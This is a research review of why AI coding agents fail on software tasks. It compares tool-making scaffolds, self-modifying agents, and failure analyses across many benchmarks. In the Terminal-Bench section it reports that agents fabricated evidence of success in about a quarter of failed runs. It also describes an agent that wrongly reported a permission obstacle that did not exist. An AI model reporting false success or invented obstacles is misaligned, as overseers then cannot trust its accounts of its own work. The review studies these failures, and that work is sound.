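Playwright didn't help because an agent can't find the most common fault by clicking buttons in a browser. That fault was in deployment with Docker, a program that packages software in containers. Deployment failed the first time in 40 of the 90 builds (44%), often because a component of the database wouldn't install in the container.

In all 40 cases, the agent fixed the container after one message describing the error, so it already had the skill and tools for the repair and lacked only the error report. A program that built the container and reported errors could have provided that, as Mehta accepts. But at the higher reasoning setting, without the polish instruction, 17 of 18 containers worked the first time with no such program. Either a better tool or more reasoning can prevent the same failure, which is also why the credit each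 gets in the two-by-two table depends on which is added first.

Some of the failures may have come from a difference in environments. Mehta tested the builds on a Windows computer, and the agents may have worked in a different environment on that machine, so a program could run for the agent and fail when Mehta tested it. He also studied only one application, with one human grader, and did not assign the settings at random. The Playwright finding is best read as a reason to find out where an agent fails before giving it a new tool.

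### The access that these experiments leave out

Some of these researchers directly observed the effect of internet access. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's own fix from GitHub, where it was published, in 71% of their attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

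Both teams cut off the network for their main results so that agents couldn't raise their scores by looking up the answers. An engineer should use an existing fix for her bug if she finds one, but the invoicing firm's date function is private and no one has published a correction for it. A score raised that way would therefore be a misleading guide to how well the agent would do there.

None of the experiments gave an agent a company inbox, a login to customers' records or permission to release software to paying users. Mehta's containers only had to run on his own computer. Nearly all the scaffolds already let the model edit files and run commands, so the comparisons mostly show the effect of changing the tools of an agent that already has the basic ones. They can't show how many more jobs an agent would finish if an administrator gave it a login.

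## Whether agents make their own tools and use the ones they have

An agent with a command line can write programs, so it can make tools that its scaffold doesn't include. The tool-building argument assumes that agents don't do this, and that they fail because they lack programs they could have written. Researchers have tested this by asking agents to make tools, and by observing which tools agents use when nobody tells them which to use.

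### An agent that writes tools while it works

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes little in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold except its instructions. The agent still gets a project's code and a bug report, and it still acts only by typing commands. It can take up to 250 steps and spend $3 on each bug.

The new instructions tell the agent that it can write its own tools in Python and give a short example. They instruct it to write at least a simple program for editing files. Other tools can serve any purpose and need not be useful for any other bug.

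Xia and colleagues also used a message attached to each command's output to ask the agent to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help, even if basic commands could do the same thing.

The agent makes a tool by typing a command that saves a script as a file. It uses the tool by running that file, and can rewrite it if it doesn't work well. The agent starts each new bug without the tools it made for the last one.

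One agent wrote its own editor, which printed a warning if the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. Sed, a common command for replacing text, reports success even in that case, so an agent using it can treat a bug as fixed when it has changed nothing.

Another agent was fixing a bug in Open Library, a book catalogue. Some of the project's test files were in MARC, a format for library records that is hard to read as plain text. The agent wrote a program that used the project's own code to open a MARC file and print the languages and other details recorded in it. An engineer new to library software might well have done the same.

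### How much the tools helped

With Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent resolved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.2% for mini-SWE-agent. The table gives results for other models, including some from a test on 50 of the 500 tasks.

| Model | All 500 tasks: without and with tool-making | 50 tasks: without and with tool-making |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | no result | 44% and 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% and 63.0% | 60% and 58% |
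| GPT-5 | 65.0% and 68.4% | 60% and 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no result | 58% and 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% and 75.4% | 62% and 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% and 77.4% | no result |

On the full benchmark, all four models scored 3 to 5 points higher when they could make their own tools than they did with mini-SWE-agent. Xia and colleagues made one attempt at each task and took the mini-SWE-agent scores from published results, so any one gain could be luck. But if tool-making made no difference, the chance of all four models improving would be only about 1 in 16.

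Xia and colleagues concluded that stronger models benefit more. The clearest evidence is GPT-5-Nano, which did much worse because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Among the better models the pattern is weak. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four, gained exactly as much as GPT-5-Mini, the weakest. A model seems to need a certain level of ability to benefit at all, but there is little evidence that the benefit keeps growing with ability beyond that level.

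With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent resolved 45.8% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which are harder and span four programming languages. SWE-agent, which comes with ready-made tools for viewing and editing files, resolved 43.6% with the same model. The difference is about 16 tasks and could easily be luck. Still, the tools Live-SWE-agent made for itself worked about as well as those in SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines that people wrote.

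It's less clear that the tools themselves caused the gains. On the 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 31 with no instructions about tools. With only the opening instructions, it made an average of 2.9 tools per task and resolved 32. Adding the message after each command raised the number resolved by six, to 38, but raised the average number of tools only to 3.3.

Xia and colleagues think the message led the agent to make tools that suited the bug better. But stopping to review its work may have helped the agent, whatever it then built. A message that asked for a review without mentioning tools would have separated the two explanations. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence against the second. They gave agents optional tools for writing down thoughts and tracking hypotheses, which made little difference. However, an agent can ignore these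 tools more easily than a message that follows every command.

Both of Live-SWE-agent's scores were records in November 2025, but the benchmarks have since lost much of their value. In February 2026, OpenAI warned in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the tasks and their solutions were increasingly appearing in models' training data. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so even an engineer who fixed every task correctly might score well below 100%.

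OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but Dan and colleagues found hidden requirements in it. Several current models solve most of the tasks in their corrected version, so 45.8% is no longer close to the best score. These faults matter less when comparing agents with and without tool-making, because both attempted the same tasks.

### Systems that rewrite their scaffold between tasks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that improves an agent's scaffold between tasks. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, an imaginary program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. The system repeats four steps:

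1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own work on the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The agent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model throughout. The agents invented an editor that could show and replace selected lines, whereas the original handled only whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a bug and have a model choose the best.

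A gain of 30 points with an unchanged model is weaker support for the tooling-gap explanation than it appears, because much of the improvement made up for a poor starting point. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a basic agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent scored only 19.0%, and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent, which is about a hundred lines of code, scores 52.8% on the full benchmark.

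One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Live-SWE-agent's tool-making added 12 cents per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the same money would cover it on more than 180,000 tasks. Xia and colleagues report that Live-SWE-agent also scored higher on 60 shared tasks, 65.0% against 53.3%, but they took the second figure from an earlier comparison by other researchers, so the two agents may not have used the same model. An evolved scaffold can be reused on every later task, an advantage that the price comparison leaves out.

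Later systems cost less or perform better. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that a similar run cost about $13,000. It also lists the changes behind the best agents, and a change to how they handled tests helped more than twice as much as a new tool for extracting pieces of code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system that reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks with a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

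### Tools for warehouse alarms

An agent that does the same job thousands of times has more reason to build tools than one that fixes a single bug. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent at Amazon. It responds to alarms from the docks where warehouses sort and load packages. When robots stand idle or make too many errors, the agent follows a written procedure to find the cause and choose a response, such as rerouting packages or shutting a robot down.

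The procedure contains 44 yes-or-no questions about data from the warehouse, and one alarm usually requires answering three to ten of them. The agent used to write new code each time it answered a question, although the questions stayed the same. Each question took 10 to 20 exchanges with the model. Kujanpää and colleagues instead had a model write a tool for each question in advance.

First, an agent answers the question for three past alarms and records its code, the data it received and whether its answer was right. A model then writes a tool based on the procedure and this record. The system tests the tool on 100 to 200 past alarms with known answers. If any answers are wrong, the model diagnoses the problem and rewrites the tool, up to three times. The system then uses the version that got the most alarms right.

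Kujanpää and colleagues then tested the tools on a separate set of labelled cases, and counted a tool as correct only if it got all of them right. The model GLM-4.7 produced correct tools 75.7% of the time when it had only the written procedure. Adding the record of real data alone raised this to 84.9%, adding testing and repairs alone raised it to 89.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.5%. The repairs matter because even strong models often fail to write a correct tool in one attempt, according to *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark for tool-making.

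The tools cut the median time to handle an alarm by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the agent's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Without the tools, the agent sometimes looked at a similar but wrong measurement, or found the right answer and then reported it incorrectly. The whole set took about 800,000 tokens to make and saved nearly 8,800 output tokens per alarm. If we treat all tokens as equal, the savings made up for the tokens used to build the tools after about 90 alarms. Amazon has used the tools on more than 5,000 alarms.

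People still had to supply a lot:

- **The procedure.** Amazon's staff had already decided which questions to ask, and therefore which tools the system needed.
- **The known answers.** Experts explained how to answer each question, and the researchers wrote a program that applied their explanations to past alarms. These labels helped but weren't essential, since a version without any still produced correct tools 91.6% of the time.
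- **Clarifications.** Four questions caused almost all the remaining errors. One of them, for example, was ambiguous about the period over which to average. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, adding labelled cases raised the share of correct tools from 94.5% to 96.6%, and clarifying the procedure raised it to 99.9%.
- **Approval.** People review each new version of a tool before it goes into use.

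The ambiguous question is a clear case of missing context. A better programmer couldn't have worked out which period the procedure's author meant, but could have asked.

### Tools that agents have but don't use

A tool only helps an agent that uses it. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents in VS Code, a popular code editor with a debugger and many other features. The agents looked at the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, much as people do. The newest main model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so the results are for agents that are now about a year and a half old.

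The best of these agents scored 22.9% on 300 tasks. When agents could also edit files and run commands through two text tools, the best score rose to 50.7%. VS Code already let them do both, but its interface suited people better than agents, and the agents often clicked in the wrong place or typed into the wrong box.

Four tasks involved reorganising code, for instance by renaming something everywhere in a project, and failures there had less to do with seeing the screen. Replacing a name by hand is risky because the same word may mean something else in another file. VS Code can rename it safely if the user selects the name, presses F2 and types a new one. Claude succeeded at one of the four tasks, and at three after Aggarwal and Welleck mentioned the rename feature.

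Four tasks are too few to measure the effect, but the hint only pointed Claude to a tool it already had. Hints about the debugger were less useful. Agents could sometimes set the program to pause at a certain line, but then couldn't see on the screen where it had paused.

Newer models depend less on text tools. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold in which the agent does everything by typing commands and gets a screenshot only when it requests one. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully completed 25.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 13.9% in the official results, where the agent worked mainly through the screen. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 27.6%, compared with 27.3% in the official results, though typing commands still cut the cost by more than half.

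Agents still leave tools unused, sometimes for good reason. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026), three recent models looked for the faulty code in a program and could use a debugger. On programs that the researchers hadn't altered, the models used it in fewer than 1% of attempts. They were right at least 98% of the time without it, and encouraging them to use it added less than one percentage point to their accuracy.

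*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents given CodeGraph, a tool that can show how the parts of a program depend on each other, used it mainly to read code, which they could have done without it. They used the tool in 74% to 97.5% of tasks, but only 0.6% to 7.2% of their queries were about what calls a function or what a change would affect. In the Auckland job, one such query about the date function would show that the tax reports also use it. An agent might find this with an ordinary text search, so the low percentages don't prove that agents miss such connections.

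### Whether agents build tools without being asked

Live-SWE-agent can't show whether agents make tools on their own initiative, because it instructs them to. Even the ordinary instructions for mini-SWE-agent recommend writing a script that reproduces the bug. The scores "without tool-making" therefore probably still benefit from some programs the agents wrote.

Other evidence suggests that agents readily write small programs, so the claim that they don't build the tools they lack is too broad. Xu and colleagues compared six sets of tools with similar abilities and found that agents with only a command line commonly write and run Python scripts. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script in 84.8% of the OSWorld tasks, 776 files in total. Their scaffold gives the agent a workspace intended for this, so the behaviour was not entirely spontaneous, but the agent decided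 what to write.

Agents less often build something that lasts. GPT-5.6 Sol reused only about a quarter of its files. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested whether encouraging agents to make reusable tools would help. They gave agents a series of office tasks, a folder for storing tools, and instructions to make tools they could reuse. Some tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, and others from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law.

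| Tasks and model | Score with a command line | Score when encouraged to keep tools | Tools made |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany (174 tasks), Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 67.1% | 21 |
| TheAgentCompany (174 tasks), GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% | 12 |
| APEX-Agents (480 tasks), Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 46.9% | 32 |
| APEX-Agents (480 tasks), GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 45.9% | 10 |

The agents made few tools, and saving them brought no detectable improvement. With GPT-5.5, commands that used a saved tool failed more often than newly written ones. The agents may have been right not to build more, because a strong model can rewrite a short script in seconds. A saved copy helps little unless the same question comes up thousands of times, as at the warehouse.

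Mak and colleagues also tested the agents with a set of ready-made tools and no command line. On TheAgentCompany, the agents scored 22 to 24 points higher with only a command line, which let them write their own programs, than with the 60 ready-made tools.

When Xu and colleagues gave three models simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, the weakest, Qwen3Coder-30B, gained the most in consistency. The share of bugs it could be expected to solve nine times in a row rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. But GPT-5-Nano's failure suggests that weak models are also the least able to make such tools. Asking an agent to write its own tools may therefore help models of middling ability most, because they can make the tools and still benefit from them.

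Training can improve a model's ability to make tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for making tools that still work on harder problems. A small model with 4 billion weights learned to write tools that a model less than a tenth its size could use.

### What prompted tool-making says about the three explanations

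Letting coding agents write their own programs added 3 to 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3 Pro still failed 22.6% of the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine made larger gains, but from a much poorer starting point. These results count against one version of the tooling-gap explanation, in which agents fail mainly because they lack programs that are easy to write. If that were true, letting agents write them should have helped much more. Agents may still need tools that are too hard for them to build during a task.

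The intelligence-gap explanation also needs some revision. A general reminder doesn't make the model more capable, so an agent that builds a useful tool after getting one already had the ability to build it. Critics can fairly answer that a good engineer wouldn't need a reminder after every command. But the same message can be reused for every bug, which makes this weakness much easier to fix than the poor judgement behind the failed matplotlib repair. A hint that names the right tool, as in the renaming tasks, takes more work because somebody has to know what each task needs.

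These experiments provide almost no evidence about the effect of missing access, because the agent that wrote the MARC reader already had the files and Amazon had already connected its agent to the warehouse data.

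## How agents fail on large coding tasks with full tools

Some coding benchmarks supply every tool their tasks require, so a missing tool shouldn't explain agents' failures on them. The agent may instead have lacked information or used it badly. Several of these benchmarks also include much larger tasks than the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, up to adding features to programs with millions of lines of code.

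Repeating a failed task helps show whether the agent lacked tools. If it succeeds on another attempt with the same tools and instructions, those were probably sufficient the first time.

### Fifteen models in the same development environment

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a development environment with 17 tools. Like code editors such as Cursor, the environment let the agent search and edit code, run commands, call a web service and query a database. The 80 tasks came from eight unpublished projects, so no model could have learned the solutions in training. Each model attempted every task five times.

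| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 88.75% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.25% | 71.25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5% | 8.75% |
| Command R+ | 0% | 7.5% |

The environment was clearly not enough for the weaker models, but two stronger ones, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 77 of the 80 tasks between them. The main results don't include a comparison without the environment, so they don't show how much it helped.

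DeepSeek V3.2 solved 25 tasks on the first attempt and 57 within five attempts. It had the tools and information it needed from the start for the 32 tasks it solved only on later attempts, so its first attempts at them failed for some other reason, such as a bad early decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only one more task when given four more attempts. Nearly all its failures were on nine tasks that it never solved.

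Some failures were near misses. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of the 12 tests in all five attempts. Mateega and colleagues think the models probably got the output format or an unusual case wrong. GPT 5.2 solved the task, so the instructions were sufficient for at least one model. The others may have reasonably read an unclear sentence differently, so missing information might explain some of the near misses. Poor judgement or skill probably explains most of the other failures, and a missing tool probably explains very few.

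### Errors that start early and stay hidden

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a written task, a command line and a container to work in, then tests the result. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed runs on 89 of its tasks. They covered seven models, each paired with three scaffolds. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are more than a year old. The pairings passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% with one scaffold and 40% with another, although both gave it a command line.

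For each of 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues identified the error that determined the failure, and then its cause. In 57.9% of the runs it was an *epistemic error*, meaning that the agent ignored, forgot or misread information already available to it.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% | Poor judgement |
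| Epistemic: neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% | Poor judgement |
| Epistemic: misreading output, ignoring evidence or acting too soon | 12.2% | Poor judgement |
| Not knowing enough about a subject, tool or programming interface | 24.0% | Missing information or a limit of the model |
| Choosing a reasonable strategy but carrying it out badly | 8.8% | A limit of the model |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% | Missing tool or access |
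| Other | 0.6% | Unclear |

In one task, an agent using Gemini had to create a shared folder and control who could use it. It first tried sudo, which runs commands with an administrator's rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then tried a two-part command that would create the folder without sudo and, only if that worked, use sudo to create a group of users. The same message came back, which meant that the first part had worked and the folder now existed. But the agent decided that it had no access and eventually built everything somewhere else. Its last check showed that the folder it built there belonged to root, the administrator's account, so the agent probably had full permission from the start.

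Anyone who relied on this agent's own account of the problem would have counted the failure as evidence for the tooling gap.

Errors like this tend to come early. A typical failed run lasted 27 steps, but half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point from which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It saw an error only at step 23, when it tried to save the work with Git, which records changes to code.

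Agents rarely stopped once a run had become unrecoverable. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after that point. In another 24%, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong fault, and these repairs took up 39% of all wasted steps. Agents also fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually after the run had become unrecoverable.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs. Agents responded to such a sign in 92% of successful runs, but they responded before it was too late in only 37% of failed runs. The gap exists partly because the first sign in many failed runs appeared after the agent could no longer recover. An earlier check would have helped in those cases, just as an error report helped agents repair their failed container deployments. For example, GPT-5 could have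 printed the name of its current folder at step 3 with the tools it already had.

The 8.8% share for obstacles in the environment is probably too low, because Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that broke off, mostly due to faults in the infrastructure or scaffold. On the 89 tasks, 75 runs were missing. If all 75 were tool failures, the share would rise to about 14%. The researchers also left out other tasks because too many runs were incomplete.

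The 24.0% with gaps in knowledge are the hardest to classify as missing tools or missing intelligence. An agent that doesn't know a program's options lacks information, but it can often get that information from the program's help page.

### Requirements that agents overlook

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents a larger job in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. They chose 50 published Python packages, wrote a requirements document for each, and had agents build the packages from scratch. They use "end-to-end" to mean from written requirements to tested code, which excludes the vague email at the start of the Auckland job and the release at the end.

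Every agent used the same SWE-agent tools and ran on either Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best arrangement used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a developer that wrote the program and then as a tester that checked and corrected it. It met 53.5% of the requirements, compared with 43.0% for a single agent with the same model. Adding a designer before the developer lowered the figure to 32.8%, probably because the developer followed the designer's flawed plan more closely than the requirements.

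Zeng and colleagues then traced 1,000 unmet requirements to their causes. Planning errors caused 55.8%, mostly because the agent overlooked requirements (27.9%) or misunderstood them (22.2%). Another 38.6% went wrong while the agent was writing the code, usually because the feature depended on another that was broken (21.0%) or the agent handled only the simplest case (12.5%). Technical problems too hard for the agent caused just 3.2% according to the results table, though the text gives 5.6%. Inadequate testing caused the remaining 5.7%.

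The overlooked requirements are failures of judgement or attention, because the agent had a document that listed them. Misunderstood requirements are harder to classify, because a model drafted the documents and the wording may have been unclear even after people revised it. We also can't classify the features that failed because they depended on a broken feature, unless we know what broke it. No category covers missing tools, and such failures were unlikely because the researchers excluded projects that needed special software or outside services.

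Repeated runs also suggest that missing tools or information don't explain the failures. All three runs of the best arrangement met the same 796 requirements, but another 526 were each met in only one run. The agent had the same tools and document every time, so it could have met those 526 in the other runs as well.

Testing may matter more than its 5.7% share suggests, because an overlooked requirement counts as a planning failure even if a good test would have caught it. The programs passed 93% of the agents' own tests, but only 60% of the tests adapted from the original packages. A separate agent adapted those tests, so its mistakes may have caused some of the failures.

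### More reading than writing

In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 22 systems, such as a reader for ZIP files and a parser for the Python language. The agents received the official standards, a fixed set of functions to implement and a tenth of the tests. They could submit their work repeatedly and learn whether it passed the hidden tests. They had to write in MoonBit, a language so new that they could find little existing code to copy.

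GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 systems and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 10 in Claude Code, the same scaffold Opus 4.6 used, so changing only the model added five. On the eight hardest systems, GPT-5.3-Codex completed five and Opus 4.6 completed four.

A failed system could be almost finished or useless. Opus 4.6 wrote a reader for YAML, a format for settings files, that passed 344 of 345 tests. It also wrote a Python parser of nearly 17,000 lines that passed none of its 653 tests.

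Zhang and colleagues also found that, on the hardest systems, the four best agents used 41% to 65% of their recorded actions to read code and 13% to 25% to write it. They concluded that reading code becomes the main bottleneck as a program grows.

| Agent's model | Systems completed | Reading, easy systems | Reading, hard systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 19 | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 17 | 50% | 65% |
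| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 35% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 25% | 44% |

Three of the four read more on harder systems, but the most successful one read slightly less. GPT-5.3-Codex also took about 300 actions on a typical hard system, compared with nearly 1,700 for its predecessor. Reading takes up much of the work, but that doesn't make it the cause of failure, since an engineer who reads carefully before changing a large program may be doing the job well.

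Zhang and colleagues did not label the causes of individual failures, so we can sort them only roughly. The agents had a compiler, tests and web search, so most failures need an explanation other than missing tools. Some tools did break. For instance, Google's scaffold cut off several runs because of apparent loops or connection errors. Missing information may also have caused some failures, because an agent may understand a standard well and still make mistakes in an unfamiliar language. But the best agent completed 19 systems in that language, so unfamiliarity did not make the work impossible for it.

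### Finding the right code in a large system

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on existing systems, where new code has to fit with the old. The systems average 2.4 million lines. Each of the 100 tasks starts from a proposal of about 5,000 words in which an open-source community describes a feature it wants, such as a new parser for Python. The human developers' solutions changed about 65 files on average.

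Twenty-eight agents, built from six models and five scaffolds, attempted the tasks without internet access. On average, they completed 3.4% of the tasks. The highest score was 14%, which Claude Opus 5 reached both in Claude Code and in the far simpler mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code, it passed only 52.7% of the tests for new features. These scores could be too high, because the projects are public and the models may have seen some of the finished features in training.

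Peng and colleagues gave each failed task one unit of blame and split it among the phases of work in which they found a problem. They gave high-confidence problems a weight of 1 and medium-confidence problems a weight of 0.6. If a run had a high-confidence problem in editing and a medium-confidence problem in finding the code, editing would receive 1/1.6, or 0.625 of the unit, and finding the code would receive 0.375.

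The table shows the average for the 28 agents, each of which had about 93 failures that the researchers could analyse.

| Phase | Units of blame | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right code | 30.9 | 33% |
| Editing the code | 25.3 | 27% |
| Checking the work | 14.0 | 15% |
| Repairing it after a failed check | 11.4 | 12% |
| Understanding the requirements | 5.6 | 6% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 6% |
| Using tools | 0.4 | under 1% |

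Tool use received between 0.0 and 1.5 units for every agent. This category covers mistakes with the tools an agent has, such as giving up after a command fails or using a path that doesn't exist, but it would not include failures caused by a missing tool. The low figures show that agents can handle the tools they have, but they may still need others. For example, a dependency-mapping tool such as CodeGraph might have prevented some of the failures to find the right code.

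In nearly all the failures blamed on finding code, the agent edited some of the files that the human developers had changed but missed others. Each agent opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that needed changes. Excluding one agent that often ran out of time, they edited only 37% to 65% of those files, so they sometimes opened a relevant file without editing it. This failure is closer to poor judgement than to missing information, as in most of the twelve short fixes that no agent got right.

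A correct solution can also change different files from the human one. The tests allow for this because they check what the program does, but the rule for classifying failures compares the files the agent changed with those in the human solution. If a run with a different design fails for another reason, the rule may wrongly attribute the failure to the files the agent didn't change.

### What agents did with more information

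Peng and colleagues also tested the role of information more directly. They extracted a list of files and an interface specification from the human solution, added both to the proposals, and gave the expanded proposals to three agents. The interface specification describes how other code calls the new functions.

| Agent | Completed with the proposal alone | Completed with the added information |
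|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

In one comparison, the information helped more than a better model did, since DeepSeek V4 Flash with it did slightly better than Opus 5 without it. But it reduced each agent's failures by only a sixth to a quarter. The best of the three agents still failed two-thirds of the tasks when given the information about where to work and what the interfaces should look like.

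Part of this gain probably came from doing the agent's reasoning for it. An engineer given the proposal would search the code and work out which existing files to change. An agent that needs to be told which files to change has weak judgement, even though telling it fixes the problem.

The added material also included names that the human developers had chosen for new files and functions, which the agents couldn't have found by searching the code. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals may also rely on earlier discussions the agents couldn't read. Because they supplied the file list and the interfaces together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

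### How reliable the failure labels are

The five studies use different labels, and the same mistake can fall under several of them. Suppose an agent in the Auckland job corrects the invoice page but doesn't change the shared date function. Zhao and colleagues would probably call this a false premise, because the agent assumed only the invoice page mattered. Peng and colleagues would call it a failure to find the code if the agent never opened the date function, and a failure to edit the code if it opened the function but didn't change it. Zeng and colleagues might say the agent misunderstood the requirement.

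Differences in tasks, models and labelling could explain much of the disagreement between the results. Requirements and planning account for about 12% of the blame in *Lolbench*, but planning alone accounts for 55.8% in the study of Python packages, where it includes overlooked and misunderstood requirements. In *Lolbench*, GPT-5.6 Luna judged the agent's understanding and plans without knowing whether the run had failed, and it was told to find no fault unless it could cite evidence. In the other study, whoever chose the label already knew that the requirement was unmet, which makes it easier to find fault with the plan.

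Zhao and colleagues took the most care over their labels. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, and two people then reviewed each failed run and decided the final label. For the causes of errors, the two people's agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. This statistic corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the kappa of 0.83 applies to the three broad categories (epistemic error, limited competence and environment), chance agreement would be about 45%, and the two people would have agreed on about 91% of runs. But both had seen the same draft labels from a model, so they may have agreed partly because each accepted the model's suggestion. Having people label the runs without a draft would be a better test.

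To test how well a model can recognise failure on its own, the same researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judge whether the agent could no longer recover. When it said yes, it was usually right, but it caught only 18% of the runs that were past recovery. Telling it the task's requirements raised this to 29%. Judging an unfinished run is harder than labelling a complete one, but the result suggests that models miss many errors, especially when they don't know what the agent was supposed to do.

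For the Python packages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements matched those of three computer science students 76% to 84% of the time, nearly as often as the students agreed with each other. These judgements were about whether the agent had met a requirement. Zeng and colleagues give no agreement figure for the harder question of why it had failed. Peng and colleagues call their own results diagnostic estimates and say that comparing them systematically with human labels would help.

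Fixed rules classify failed runs consistently, but the category names can overstate what the rules detect. Mateega and colleagues found "premature editing" in 63.0% of failed runs, which means only that the agent had read fewer than three files before its first edit. Reading two files may be enough to fix a fault in one. They also found "thrashing" in 28.2%, which means the agent had edited the same file more than four times, as engineers often do when fixing a difficult bug. To show that these behaviors cause failures, we would need to know how often they also occur in successful runs.

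Changing one thing and running the agent again gives stronger evidence than these labels. The labels in *Lolbench* suggested that agents had trouble finding the right code, but only the experiment showed how many more tasks they could complete when given added information. A similar experiment could test whether agents lack a tool by giving them a program that maps a system's dependencies and counting how many of the same failures disappear.

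## How agents fail in real and simulated jobs

Hidden tests can show whether code works, but an employer has to judge the whole job. An agent might correct every invoice date and then send the Auckland customer a misleading explanation, which the tests wouldn't catch. Several groups have therefore judged agents' work as an employer, client or developer would. Some also gave the agents accounts, files and simulated colleagues, so lack of access explains fewer of the failures.

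### Epoch's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

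Epoch checked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026). Epoch would still have rejected every one of these outputs, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble designing an experiment that someone could run.

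The models were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one. The examples gave the model the context it needed, but it didn't pick up the style from them.

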